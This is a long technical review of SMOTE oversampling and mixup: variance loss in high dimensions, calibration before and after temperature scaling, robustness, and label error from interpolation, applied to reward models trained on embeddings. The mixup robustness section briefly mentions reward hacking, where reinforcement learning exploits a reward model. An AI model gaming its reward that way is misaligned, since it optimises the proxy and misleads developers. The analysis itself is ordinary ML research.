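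In high dimensions, even the nearest neighbor is far away. With two independent normal features and 1,000 examples, a typical point near the center has a neighbor about 0.05 away, while random pairs are about 1.8 apart. With 4,096 such features, random pairs are about 90 apart, and the nearest of 1,000 examples is only about 3% closer. Interpolating with the nearest example instead of a random one reduces the loss of variance from 33% to about 31%.

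Elreedy and Atiya (2019), in *A Novel Distribution Analysis for SMOTE oversampling method in Handling Class Imbalance*, measured the loss of variance on real data by drawing small samples from large classes, applying SMOTE, and comparing the total variance of the synthetic points with that of the whole class.

| Dataset | Loss with 3 features | 5 features | 10 features | All features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
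| Adult (14 features) | 11.1% | 17.2% | 23.4% | 25.2% |
| Credit Card (28 features) | 10.7% | 16.2% | 22.6% | 27.5% |
| Client Default (23 features) | 10.6% | 16.5% | 17.8% | 22.7% |

By the one-sixth rule, a loss of 27.5% means that squared distances between parents averaged roughly 83% of those between random pairs, even with only 28 features. On Credit Card, going from 50 examples to 500 reduced the loss only from 31.9% to 26.5%. Using 20 neighbors instead of one raised the loss from 25.3% to 29.8%. The direction of these effects is more certain than their size, because the paper's other results for the Adult data show losses of 2% and 6% at what look like similar settings.

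### What the shrinkage does to classifiers

Blagus and Lusa (2013), in *SMOTE for high-dimensional class-imbalanced data*, derived the two-thirds result and examined its effects on seven types of classifier. Their proofs assume that a seed and its neighbor behave like independent draws. Their simulations supported this assumption for high-dimensional but not low-dimensional data.

SMOTE leaves the class mean unchanged in their analysis, but it makes the training examples dependent on one another. In the idealized case above, each feature of a synthetic point has a correlation of 0.61 with the same feature of either parent, and 0.75 with the same feature of another synthetic point on the same segment. A thousand synthetic patients therefore carry much less information than a thousand real ones, and a statistical test that treats them as independent gives p-values that are too small.

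Synthetic examples are also about 9% closer to a new case than real examples are, because the squared distance to a synthetic example averages 5/3 of the total variance, compared with twice the total variance for a real one. When all distances are nearly equal, this gap determines which example is nearest. Blagus and Lusa simulated 80 examples, 36 of them in the smaller class, with pure noise as features. With 300 features, the nearest neighbor of any test case was a synthetic point, so a nearest-neighbor classifier would assign every case to the smaller class.

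Without a correction, most of the classifiers favored the common class. The table shows how SMOTE changed that bias in simulations.

| Classifier | With 5 features | With 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors | less bias | most cases assigned to the rare class, but roughly balanced after selecting 40 features |
| Nearest shrunken centroids | less bias | less bias, but only after selecting features |
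| Penalized logistic regression | less bias | slightly less bias |
| Random forest, decision tree | somewhat less bias | slightly less bias |
| Support vector machine | somewhat less bias | more bias |
| Linear discriminant analysis | almost no change | almost no change |
| Quadratic discriminant analysis | little change | more bias |

Quadratic discriminant analysis performs worse with SMOTE because it estimates a separate variance for each class, and SMOTE makes one of those variances too small. Linear discriminant analysis uses class means and a shared variance.

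Nearest-neighbor classifiers failed in the same way on real data. One dataset had 22,283 gene measurements for each of 247 breast tumors, 34 of which lacked estrogen receptors. Without SMOTE, a five-nearest-neighbor classifier correctly identified 27% of those 34 tumors and 97% of the others. With SMOTE, it identified 98% of the tumors without receptors but only 13% of the others, and its ROC-AUC fell from 0.77 to 0.67. Adjusting the classification threshold instead of using SMOTE gave 71% and 79%, respectively.

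A linear reward head is closest to the penalized logistic regression in the table, where SMOTE had little effect on which class the model chose. The probabilities could still be too extreme, because an artificially compact rare class looks better separated from the common one and the model fits too steep a slope. Suppose the rare class makes up 10% of the data and SMOTE balances the classes by adding eight synthetic points for each real one. If the synthetic points have two thirds of the real points' variance, the combined rare class has 70% of it, and the average over both classes is 85%. Linear discriminant analysis divides by that average, so its log-odds are 17% too steep, which gives a calibration slope of 0.85. This may partly explain why van den Goorbergh and colleagues found slopes below 1 after SMOTE, although none of the calibration studies tested it.

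### Copies in the limit, gaps at the edge

More data bring neighbors closer together. Sakho, Malherbe and Scornet (2024), in *Do we need rebalancing strategies?*, proved that the typical distance between a SMOTE point and its seed is of order $(K/n)^{1/d}$, where $K$ is the number of neighbors, $n$ the number of rare examples and $d$ the dimension. If $K$ stays at 5 while $n$ grows, this distance goes to zero and the synthetic points converge to the true distribution. *Theoretical Convergence of SMOTE-Generated Samples* (2026) also proves this convergence and finds it faster with fewer neighbors. But the points converge only because they become near-copies of their seeds, so in this limit SMOTE adds hardly anything to plain duplication.

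With many features, no realistic dataset comes near that limit. For $K = 5$ neighbors and $n = 1{,}000$ examples, $(K/n)^{1/d}$ is 0.07 in 2 dimensions, 0.72 in 16 and 0.999 in 4,096. Halving this value requires $2^d$ times as much data, or 65,536 times as much in 16 dimensions.

Elreedy, Atiya and Kamalov (2023), in *A theoretical distribution analysis of synthetic minority oversampling technique (SMOTE)*, derived an exact formula for the density of SMOTE points. SMOTE spreads points evenly along the segment between a seed and a neighbor. For a neighbor at distance $r$, this changes the density at distance $s$ from the seed by a factor of $r^{d-2}/s^{d-1}$, which grows very large near the seed. In two dimensions, the only case they tested numerically, the overall density for a uniform disk was close to the true one. The concentration around each seed increases with dimension because half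 of the points on a segment fall in the half closer to the seed, but a ball of half the radius has only $1/2^d$ of the volume. In 16 dimensions, half of the synthetic points would fall within 1/65,536 of the volume around each seed.

Interpolation produces too few points near the edge of the class. It can't produce a point outside the convex hull of the examples, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. Sakho and colleagues also proved that, for a ball-shaped class, SMOTE's density falls to zero at the boundary even where the true density does not. With five neighbors and a large sample, the shell where this happens is extremely thin. Using more neighbors makes the synthetic points more varied but thickens the shell. The shell also matters more as dimension grows, because the outer tenth of a ball's radius contains 27% of its volume in 3 dimensions and 81% in 16. The best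 and worst responses to a prompt presumably lie toward the edge of the distribution, where synthetic points would be scarcest.

To avoid both problems, Sakho and colleagues drew new points from a normal distribution fitted to each seed and its neighbors, so the points can fall outside the hull. With random forests on six very imbalanced datasets, average PR-AUC was 0.409 with this method, 0.391 with SMOTE, and 0.388 with no rebalancing. But on the dataset with the most features, 29, the method did worse than no rebalancing (0.747 against 0.776). Estimating a full covariance matrix also requires at least as many neighbors as features, so an embedding would need thousands.

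### The cost of transfer

A distorted distribution need not produce a worse classifier. Xia and Klusowski (2026), in *Classification Imbalance as Transfer Learning*, connected the two. They suppose that a developer has imbalanced data but wants a classifier that does well on a population with equal classes. Its excess risk is its average loss on that population minus the loss of the best possible classifier. For a bounded loss and the right number of synthetic points, they proved that, up to constants and smaller terms,

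$$\text{excess risk} \;\lesssim\; \text{error rate with balanced data} \;+\; \text{cost of transfer}$$

The first term is the error that would remain if all the data came from the balanced population. The second accounts for the error added by using a generated rare class. In the general theorem, it is the total variation distance between the generated and true distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same event. The proof pairs each synthetic point with a hypothetical draw from the true distribution so that the two match as often as possible. They differ with probability equal to this distance, and each mismatch can change the loss only by a bounded amount.

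This version gives no information about duplication or SMOTE. Their points lie only on the observed examples or on the segments between them, where a continuous distribution has zero probability, so the distance is always 1. Xia and Klusowski therefore bounded each method separately. For $N$ real rare examples, duplication does about as well, up to logarithmic factors, as training on $2N$ examples from the balanced population. SMOTE's bound has the same terms plus an extra one, because it moves each copy toward a neighbor. If the loss changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance and no example is farther than $D$ from the origin, the extra term is

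$$LD\left(6\Big(\frac{k}{N}\Big)^{1/d} + \frac{k\,5^d+1}{\sqrt{N}}\right)$$

Xia and Klusowski summarize the penalty as $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the dimension. For $N$ = 1,000, that is 0.03 in 2 dimensions, about 0.65 in 16 and 0.998 in 4,096. Reducing it to 0.1 in 16 dimensions would take $10^{16}$ examples. Ahmad, Mousavi Kalan and colleagues derived a bound with the same exponent under different assumptions in *Concentration and excess risk bounds for imbalanced classification with synthetic oversampling* (2025).

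These are upper limits on the damage, so a larger one doesn't prove that SMOTE is worse. Two points within distance $D$ of the origin are at most $2D$ apart, so moving a point can do at most $2LD$ of damage. With five neighbors and 1,000 examples in 16 dimensions, the first part of the bracket is already 4.3 and the second is about 24 billion, so the formula gives no guarantee for SMOTE.

The simulations are better evidence of actual harm. Xia and Klusowski gave both classes a normal distribution with the same covariance, kept the class means one unit apart in every dimension, put 10% of the examples in the rare class, and fitted logistic regression after SMOTE or duplication. SMOTE had the larger excess risk in almost every setting, often by a wide margin. The ratio of SMOTE's excess risk to duplication's grew with dimension and, once the dimension was moderately large, with sample size.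 The theory predicts this pattern, since duplication's error shrinks quickly with more data and SMOTE's hardly shrinks. But the simulated data spread equally in every direction, which is the worst case for SMOTE and may be unlike embeddings.

Xia and Klusowski also analyzed an alternative, which is to train on the original data and correct the probabilities for prior shift. They recommend it especially for text and images, where realistic synthetic examples are hard to generate. Its error bound is larger than the bound for duplication by a factor that grows as the rare class gets rarer. The factor is about 3 when that class is 10% of the data.

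### Ambient and intrinsic dimension

The $d$ in these formulas is the ambient dimension, the number of coordinates. Data can have a much lower intrinsic dimension, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying within the data. A helix in three-dimensional space has an intrinsic dimension of one. Neighbor distances depend on the intrinsic dimension, so SMOTE's penalty might too. Xia and Klusowski did not prove a version of the result that uses intrinsic dimension, but they note that their rates may not account for hidden structure.

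Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025), in *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, estimated the intrinsic dimension of last-token states in 28 openly released models as they answered multiple-choice questions. The estimates rose in the middle layers and fell in later ones. They ranged from about 5 to 38, while the states themselves had 768 to 4,096 coordinates. Putting those estimates into $N^{-1/d}$ gives 0.25 to 0.83 for 1,000 examples, so even if the intrinsic dimension is the right one to use, the penalty could range from moderate to severe. Open-ended responses may also vary in more ways than answers to multiple-choice questions.

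The estimates of intrinsic dimension are doubtful. Schulte and Rügamer (2026), in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, showed that the usual estimators greatly underestimate high intrinsic dimensions. They also proved that intrinsic dimension can't increase from one layer to the next in networks whose layers can stretch distances only by a limited factor. Since the estimates do increase in early layers, they can't be tracking the true dimension. For language models, the true dimension is strictly zero because texts form a countable set of separate points.

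For interpolation, the number of coordinates matters less than the distance between neighbors. Schulte and Rügamer measured this distance for 10,000 text passages in three models with 4,096 coordinates. Distances to the first and the 64th neighbor grew by similar amounts through the early layers, which left the passages at similar distances from one another. The 64th of 10,000 neighbors is still among the nearest 1%, so these measurements don't show how much closer near neighbors are than random pairs, although the pattern resembles the high-dimensional case, in which a near neighbor is hardly better than a random partner. A developer could find out by dividing the mean squared distance between the pairs SMOTE interpolates by that between random pairs. One third of this ratio is approximately the share of variance that interpolation would remove.

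The same experiments show why vector length alone is a poor check. The average cosine similarity between passages was about 0.2 in Llama and Mistral models and 0.8 in a Pythia model. If two vectors have equal lengths, their average is 23% shorter than either one at a similarity of 0.2, but only 5% shorter at 0.8. High similarity can mean that all the vectors share a large common component, which averaging preserves. The remaining component, which distinguishes one response from another, can still lose a third of its variance.

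Low intrinsic dimension also doesn't guarantee that interpolated points are realistic, because the data may lie on a curved surface. Abhishek, Brown and Hamarneh (2022), in *Multi-Sample ζ-mixup*, applied mixup to 8,192 points on a helix, and many of the new points landed in the hollow middle. When they gave one example more weight than all the others combined, the new points stayed closer to the curve. Mixing near neighbors also helps. On a curve of radius $R$, the midpoint of two neighbors a short distance $s$ apart is about $s^2/(8R)$ from the curve, so halving $s$ reduces the error by three quarters. Ordinary mixup doesn't get this benefit because it pairs examples at random.

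### Interpolating in a learned space

Another approach is to learn a space in which interpolation works better. DeepSMOTE (Dablain, Krawczyk and Chawla, 2022) does this for images. It trains an encoder that compresses each image to a short vector and a decoder that turns the vectors back into images. It then applies SMOTE to the vectors of the rare class and decodes the results. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey, says DeepSMOTE improves classification of imbalanced image data and attributes this partly to distances being more meaningful in the compressed space. *From SMOTE to Mixup for Deep Imbalanced Classification* (2023) notes the drawback that the encoder and decoder need a separate training stage.

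Compression reduces the number of dimensions, but not necessarily enough. LENS, which trains reward models on synthetic embeddings, uses a learned 16-dimensional space, where SMOTE's penalty for 1,000 examples would still be 0.65. According to the survey, decoded samples also stay on the original data manifold, but this depends on how well the decoder handles vectors that no training image produced. A person can look at decoded images and reject bad ones, but doing the same for a reward model would require a decoder that turns synthetic vectors into text.

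## When does mixing examples and labels improve calibration and robustness?

Mixup pairs examples at random, so its mixed points have a third less variance than the original examples when the weight $\lambda$ is uniformly distributed. It still usually makes image classifiers more accurate, and it often improves the calibration of their probabilities, mainly because the intermediate labels limit how confident the model can become. But developers can often correct the probabilities as well or better by dividing all scores by a constant fitted to held-out data after training.

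### How mixed labels limit confidence

Suppose a classifier with a linear head gives example A (label 1) a score of 3 and example B (label 0) a score of −3. The predicted probabilities of label 1 are then 0.95 and 0.05. A mixture of three quarters A and one quarter B has the label 0.75. Its score is 1.5, so its predicted probability is 0.82 and its loss is 0.58. Scaling up the weights until the scores are 10 and −10 reduces the loss on A from 0.05 to almost zero, which is why ordinary training keeps widening the gap. But it also raises the mixture's score to 5 and its probability to 0.993, which increases the mixture's loss to 1.26.

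*A Survey of Mix-based Data Augmentation* (Cao, Zhou et al., 2022) describes mixup as encouraging a model to behave linearly between training examples. A linear head's scores already behave this way, so mixup mainly limits their size. In a deeper network, mixup also discourages abrupt changes between examples. However, linearity may not fully explain mixup's benefits. *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning* (Zou, 2023) reports that mixing the features with one weight and the labels with another works about as well as using the same weight for both.

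The parameter $\alpha$ of the Beta distribution sets the strength of mixing. The larger of the two weights averages 0.94 when $\alpha$ is 0.1, 0.84 when it is 0.4 and 0.75 when it is 1. *On Mixup Regularization* (Carratino, Cissé and colleagues, 2020) shows that mixup is exactly equivalent to shrinking the distance of every input and label from its mean to that fraction, then adding zero-mean random noise that is correlated between input and label. With two equally common classes and $\alpha = 1$, a label of 1 becomes 0.875 on average. This change to the labels is label smoothing, an older technique that replaces fully certain labels with slightly uncertain ones. Because the network trains on inputs moved toward the mean, Carratino and colleagues also moved the test inputs toward the mean, and both accuracy and calibration improved.

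Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?*, expanded the loss around the original examples:

$$L_{\text{mixup}} \approx L_{\text{standard}} + R_1 + R_2 + R_3$$

$R_1$ and $R_2$ depend on how steeply the score changes with the input, and $R_3$ on how sharply it curves. For a linear head $R_3$ is zero and the other two simplify. Write $s_i$ for an example's score, $\bar s$ for the average score, $p_i$ for the predicted probability and $y_i$ for the label, 0 or 1. Then

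$$R_1 = \frac{\alpha}{2\alpha+1}\,\operatorname{mean}_i\big[(y_i-p_i)(s_i-\bar s)\big], \qquad R_2 = \frac{\alpha}{4(2\alpha+1)}\,\operatorname{mean}_{i,j}\big[p_i(1-p_i)(s_i-s_j)^2\big]$$

$R_2$ penalizes differences between scores, most heavily for examples whose predicted probability is near one half. $R_1$ adds a penalty for examples that are on the correct side of the average but whose predictions are not yet certain. On a small two-dimensional dataset, the approximation tracked the true mixup loss closely for logistic regression and a two-layer network, but it fails for very confident models. With scores of 10 and −10, both terms are nearly zero, although the exact loss on the mixture above is 1.26.

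### The original evidence on calibration

The claim that mixup improves calibration goes back to *On Mixup Training* (Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues, 2019), where mixup generally reduced expected calibration error in image classifiers trained on STL-10, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, Fashion-MNIST and ImageNet. The results below are for a ResNet-18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small photographs in 10 and 100 classes.

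| Training | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 calibration error | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mixup | 95.1% | 0.023 | 78.3% | 0.049 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 (CIFAR-10) or 0.5 (CIFAR-100) | 96.2% | 0.019 | 79.6% | 0.035 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 1 | 96.0% | 0.100 | 79.5% | 0.091 |

Strong mixing kept the gain in accuracy but made calibration much worse than it was without mixing, because the network became underconfident. Across the experiments, values of $\alpha$ between 0.2 and 0.4 gave the best calibration.

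To separate the effect of mixing labels from that of mixing images, Thulasidasan and colleagues also mixed images but gave each mixture the full label of the parent with more weight. This version supplied just as many new images but did not produce the gain in calibration.

### Parameters and sample size

Mixup corrects overconfidence, so it can help only an overconfident model. Zhang, Deng and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple case in *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration* (2022). Two equally common classes have normal distributions centered at $\theta$ and $-\theta$, with the same known variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. A linear classifier with $p$ parameters, one per feature, estimates $\theta$ by averaging the $n$ training examples after reversing the sign of those from the second class. The length of $\theta$ is bounded, and $p$ and $n$ are large.

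If $p/n$ is in a certain range above zero, some mixing distribution gives a lower expected calibration error than no mixup, with high probability. If $p/n$ is close enough to zero, mixup with any fixed mixing distribution increases the error. In a further theorem, which assumes the classes are far enough apart, the benefit of introducing a little mixup grows with $p/n$.

Noise in the estimate of $\theta$ makes the predicted log-odds too large by a factor of about $1 + \sigma^2 p/(n\|\theta\|^2)$. If $\sigma$ and the length of $\theta$ are both 1, this factor is 2 when $p = n$ and 1.01 when there are a hundred examples per parameter. Apart from a negligible term, mixup multiplies the estimate by the average of $\lambda^2 + (1-\lambda)^2$, which is 2/3 for uniform $\lambda$. With these values, mixup corrects the log-odds when $p/n$ is one half. When $p = n$, it brings them closer to correct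 but leaves them too large, and when $p/n$ is near zero, it makes log-odds that were already correct a third too small.

In this model, mixup only divides every score by a constant, so the ranking stays the same and a developer could make the identical correction after training. The pattern in $p/n$ seems to hold in real networks too, though they are more complicated. Zhang and colleagues trained fully connected networks on the CIFAR datasets, with widths from 10 to 3,000 units and up to 24 hidden layers. Mixup reduced calibration error in the larger networks and could increase it in small ones.

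For a linear reward head with 4,096 coordinates, $p/n$ is about 0.5 with 8,000 preference pairs and 0.004 with a million. These ratios are only a rough guide, because embeddings don't vary equally in all directions and developers usually fit the head by logistic regression rather than by averaging.

### Does the gain survive temperature scaling?

Temperature scaling divides all of a model's scores by one constant, chosen to minimize the loss on held-out data. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration*, compared mixup with standard training before and after this step, using four image datasets, four sizes of ResNet and three values of $\alpha$. Mixup had the lower calibration error in nearly 60% of cases before temperature scaling, but the higher error in nearly 82% afterwards. For the largest network on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs,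 mixup with $\alpha = 0.5$ reduced the error from 21.6% to 3.3% before temperature scaling. After it, the error was 1.8% with mixup and 1.3% without.

Wang and colleagues traced the damage to the softened labels, because mixup variants that softened labels were harder to calibrate after training than variants that left them unsoftened, such as mixing only within a class. But the variants with unsoftened labels lost the advantage in accuracy. The labels' role in calibration fits the 2019 finding that mixing features alone doesn't improve it. Softened labels lower confidence during training, which looks like an improvement if nothing else corrects overconfidence. They probably also push predictions that deserve different degrees of confidence toward the same softened target, and no single temperature can separate those predictions again.

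*Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (Bouniot, Mozharovskyi and d'Alché-Buc, 2023) found the same reversal with a ResNet-101, including for Manifold Mixup, which mixes hidden states instead of inputs. It also proposed a version of Mixup that mixes examples more strongly the closer their embeddings are. The table gives expected calibration error in percent, before and after temperature scaling.

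| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4.30 → 0.58 | 14.33 → 1.82 | 4.03 → 1.62 |
| Mixup | 2.20 → 1.47 | 5.77 → 2.58 | 5.49 → 1.93 |
| Manifold Mixup | 2.13 → 1.57 | 5.34 → 3.07 | 6.56 → 2.11 |
| Similarity-based mixup | 2.20 → 0.47 | 2.23 → 1.11 | 3.04 → 1.06 |

Only the similarity-based version still did better than standard training after temperature scaling. In a separate experiment on the CIFAR datasets, Bouniot and colleagues compared mixing only pairs closer together than the median distance with mixing only pairs farther apart. Mixing the closer pairs gave better calibration, which Bouniot and colleagues attribute to fewer wrong labels on the mixed points. But using only very close pairs reduced the gain in accuracy, because the synthetic examples became less varied.

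### Mixing hidden states and text

Manifold Mixup is the method most similar to training a reward model on mixed embeddings. As Shen, Yu and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mixup Augmentation with Multiple Interpolations*, it picks a layer at random for each batch, mixes the hidden states at that layer along with the labels, and passes the mixed states through the remaining layers. In their tests with one type of ResNet, the error rate on CIFAR-100 was 23.5% without mixing, 22.5% with input mixing and 21.6% with hidden-state mixing. On Tiny-ImageNet, input mixing reduced the error only from 43.5% to 43.4%, while hidden-state mixing reduced it to 41.2%.

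These gains may not carry over to a frozen backbone. In Manifold Mixup, the layers below the mixing point are also training, so the network can rearrange its hidden states until mixtures of them fit the mixed labels. This seems to take time. After 200 passes through CIFAR-100, Thulasidasan and colleagues measured a calibration error of 0.22 with Manifold Mixup in a ResNet-18, compared with 0.047 for ordinary mixup. After 2,000 passes, the Manifold Mixup error had fallen to 0.06. A frozen backbone can't adapt its hidden states, so the head has to be trained on the mixtures as they are.

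There is less evidence from text, and it is older. In 2019, Thulasidasan and colleagues mixed word embeddings in convolutional networks that classified movie reviews and questions. Calibration improved on all three datasets, but the networks were small even for that time.

Current language models don't respond linearly to mixed inputs. *The Dynamics of Continuous Mixture Collapse in Language Models* (2026) replaces one token's embedding with a weighted average of several in Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, two families of open models, and follows the result through the layers. The deeper the layer, the more the response resembles a step from one token to another instead of a gradual change. Untrained copies with the same architecture respond much more linearly, so the steps come from training. A mixture of two final embeddings is therefore unlikely to match what the backbone would compute from a mixture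 of the two inputs.

Recent summaries still differ on whether mixup improves calibration. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the subject, says that mixup improves calibration and task performance but requires more compute to train. *SAMix* (2025), which adapts mixup to a sphere for networks that learn a series of tasks, says that linear mixing can worsen calibration when straight lines don't fit the geometry of the data, as with normalized embeddings.

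### Robustness to small perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the model fail. Zhang and colleagues (2020) prove that, for logistic regression that classifies its training examples correctly, the approximate mixup loss is at least as large as an approximation of the loss under the worst perturbation up to a certain size. Reducing the mixup loss therefore also limits the approximate loss under attack.

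The guarantee may cover only very small changes to an example. For $\alpha = 1$, the largest change it covers is one third of the shortest example's length times the smallest absolute cosine between the weight vector and any example. If that cosine is 0.05, the limit is about 1.7% of the shortest example's length.

In the accompanying experiment, the attack took a single step along the sign of the loss gradient on SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. The mixup model kept much higher accuracy than the standard one. Zhang and colleagues leave open what happens under larger attacks with many steps. Reinforcement learning against a reward model takes many steps and can end far from the original responses, so this result is only weak evidence about reward hacking.

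### Robustness to corrupted labels

A network that memorizes its training labels becomes confident near every example, including the mislabeled ones. Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, argue that temperature scaling can't fix this because it uses a single constant, which lowers confidence in good and bad predictions alike. They prove that when there are many classes and they overlap, temperature scaling can do asymptotically no better than assigning equal probability to every class. A generalized form of mixup, which mixes more than two examples when there are several features, avoids the problem under further assumptions, including that the non-overlapping classes are far apart.

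They then paired the classes in three image datasets, changed 25% or 50% of the training labels to the partner class, and measured the average log loss on test images.

| Dataset | Labels changed | Standard training and temperature scaling | Mixup alone | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | 2.01 | 0.82 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50% | 5.95 | 1.77 | 2.30 |
| CIFAR-100 | none | 5.50 | 2.46 | 4.61 |
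| CIFAR-100 | 50% | 8.02 | 3.54 | 4.61 |
| SVHN | 50% | 4.18 | 1.50 | 2.30 |

The last column is the logarithm of the number of classes, which is the loss when every class gets equal probability. A large enough temperature makes all classes equally likely, so temperature scaling with a well-chosen temperature should not do noticeably worse than that column. In four of the five rows it did much worse, even on CIFAR-100 with no labels changed. The fitted temperatures must have been far from the best ones, so the experiment exaggerates mixup's advantage. Mixup did beat equal probabilities in every row, but a fair comparison would need better temperatures.

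The theoretical argument is also weaker for preference data. If two of a hundred classes overlap, the correct prediction in the overlap is 50% for each of the two, while equal probabilities across all hundred would give each 1%. A preference comparison has only two outcomes, so equal probabilities are correct where judges are evenly split.

When Shen and colleagues flipped 20% of the training labels in a dataset of two intertwined spirals, hidden-state mixing gave a smoother boundary between the classes than training without mixing. In both studies the wrong labels were random errors, which mixing averages with correct labels. If judges consistently favor long answers, however, the labels of both examples in a mixture are likely to share that bias, and averaging them will preserve it.

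### Robustness to unfamiliar inputs

Bouniot and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 networks on images with added noise, blur and other corruptions. Accuracy was 72.4% with standard training, 77.5% with mixup and 77.3% with Manifold Mixup. Calibration error fell from 21.8% with standard training to 14.3% with mixup, 14.1% with Manifold Mixup and 6.9% with the similarity-based version. For a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, mixup reduced calibration error on artistic renderings of the same classes from 35.9% to 29.3%. All these results were measured without temperature scaling, so they don't show how much of the calibration improvement that simple rescaling would have achieved.

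An input that belongs to none of the classes is a harder case. A good model should have low confidence on it. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a network on STL-10, then measured how well its confidence separated familiar images from unfamiliar ones.

| Method | ROC-AUC, unfamiliar ImageNet classes | ROC-AUC, random noise |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Mixup, $\alpha$ = 0.4 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
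| Temperature scaling | 0.56 | 0.54 |

Random noise is the closest equivalent here to an off-manifold vector, and mixup helped most there. As images moved farther in random directions, the standard network lost confidence and then regained it, while the mixup network's confidence declined gradually along with its accuracy. But this test used only one architecture and one training set. Temperature scaling's poor result also depends on having several classes. With two outcomes, dividing the scores by a constant doesn't change how predictions rank by confidence, so the ROC-AUC would match standard training's.

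### When mixup works as a regularizer

Mixup acts as a regularizer when a model would otherwise be overconfident, typically because it has many parameters for the amount of data, and when the developer mixes the labels along with the features. The mixing should be mild, with $\alpha$ chosen on held-out data, and should favor similar examples. *A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) reports that very long training can reverse the gain in accuracy. If the developer has enough held-out data for temperature scaling, and future inputs will resemble the training data, better calibration is a weak reason to use ordinary mixup. Higher accuracy or lower confidence on unfamiliar inputs may still justify it.

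Preference pairs can easily fail the condition about labels. The Bradley-Terry loss always puts the preferred response first, so every pair has the label 1, and a mixture of two pairs also has the label 1 rather than a softer one. A linear head that ranks all its training pairs correctly also ranks all their mixtures correctly, and it can lower the loss on both by scaling up its weights without limit.

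Swapping the two responses in a random half of the pairs gives those pairs the label 0, so mixing them with unswapped pairs produces intermediate labels and restores the penalty on large scores. This follows from the formulas, but none of the experiments above trained a reward model.

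## When does an interpolated example carry a wrong label?

An interpolated example's label is right only if the true label changes evenly along the straight line between the two original examples. It is wrong if the interpolated point lands on a real example of another class, or if the true value rises or dips along the way. In small tabular datasets, removing the interpolated points that landed nearest the wrong class often made classifiers more accurate. Interpolated embeddings probably land mostly where there are no real examples to check their labels against.

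### Landing on a real example

Guo and colleagues define manifold intrusion as a mixed point coinciding with a real example that has a different label. When they blended a handwritten 1 and a handwritten 5 in equal parts, the result looked like an 8, but its label was half "1" and half "5". Abhishek and colleagues show more blended digits that resemble an 8 but have no share of "8" in their labels.

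The same thing can happen with three classes on a line. Suppose real examples of class A lie between 0 and 1, class B between 4 and 5, and class C between 8 and 9. A developer mixes the A example at 0.5 with the C example at 8.5, with every mixing weight equally likely.

| Where the mixture lands | How often | Its label | The truth there |
|---|---|---|---|
| among the B examples | 12.5% | roughly half A, half C | B |
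| among the A or C examples | 12.5% | at least 94% the right class | A or C, with certainty |
| in the gaps | 75% | some of A, some of C | no real examples |

Mixtures that land among the B examples have labels that give no weight to B, the correct class. Strictly, the definition also covers mixtures that land among the A or C examples, because their labels are split while each real example has one label with certainty, but that conflict is mild.

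Guo and colleagues use this distinction to explain why mixup sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. A large network can fit its training data perfectly in many ways. Labels in the gaps rule out some of these fits without contradicting any real example, as a regularizer should. An intruding point leaves no function that fits both the real data and the mixed data, so the network underfits. When trained on a fifth of the CIFAR-100 images, networks using mixup with a badly chosen $\alpha$ did worse than networks without mixup.

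Guo and colleagues expected fewer collisions when both parents have the same label, but *GenLabel* (Sohn, Shang and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example in which same-label parents cause one. Two examples of one class sit at −1 and 1, and an example of another class sits at 0. The midpoint of the first two lands exactly on the third, so it gets the wrong label with full certainty. Mixing all pairs gave a classifier with a margin (the distance from its boundary to the nearest example) of 7/16, while mixing only pairs from different classes gave the maximum, 1/2. This matters for preference data because every comparison has the same label if the preferred response always comes first.

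### How curvature becomes label error

A reward is a number, so its label can be slightly wrong as well as completely wrong. Let $f(t)$ be the true value at a fraction $t$ of the way from one example to another. A mixture that gives the second example weight $w$ lies at $t = w$, and its label is $(1-w)f(0) + wf(1)$. Expanding both ends around the mixed point gives

$$f(0) \approx f(w) - w f'(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}w^2 f''(w), \qquad f(1) \approx f(w) + (1-w) f'(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-w)^2 f''(w)$$

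In the weighted average the slope terms cancel, which leaves

$$\text{label} - \text{truth} \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,w(1-w)\,f''(w)$$

The error is zero if the true value changes in a straight line between the two examples. Otherwise it is largest for even mixtures, and it grows with the square of the distance between the examples because $f''$ is the curvature over the whole segment. *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the corresponding lower bound. If the target curves upward by at least $\rho$ everywhere, the label is too high by at least $\tfrac{\rho}{2}w(1-w)$ times the squared distance.

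The function $f(t) = 1 - 3.2\,t(1-t)$ describes two good answers with a bad blend. For example, two sets of directions to a station can both be correct, while a mixture of their turns leads somewhere else. Both ends have the value 1, so every mixture gets the label 1, but the true value at the midpoint is 0.2. The formula gives this error exactly, since $f'' = 6.4$ and $\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{4} \cdot 6.4 = 0.8$.

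Milder mixing reduces the label error. With a weight of 0.1, the true value is 0.71 and the error is 0.29. The average error is 0.53 when all weights are equally likely ($\alpha = 1$) and 0.23 when $\alpha$ is 0.2. Mixing parents that are closer together also reduces the error. Two answers at 0.25 and 0.75 each have a true value of 0.4, so their midpoint gets the label 0.4, and the error there falls from 0.8 to 0.2.

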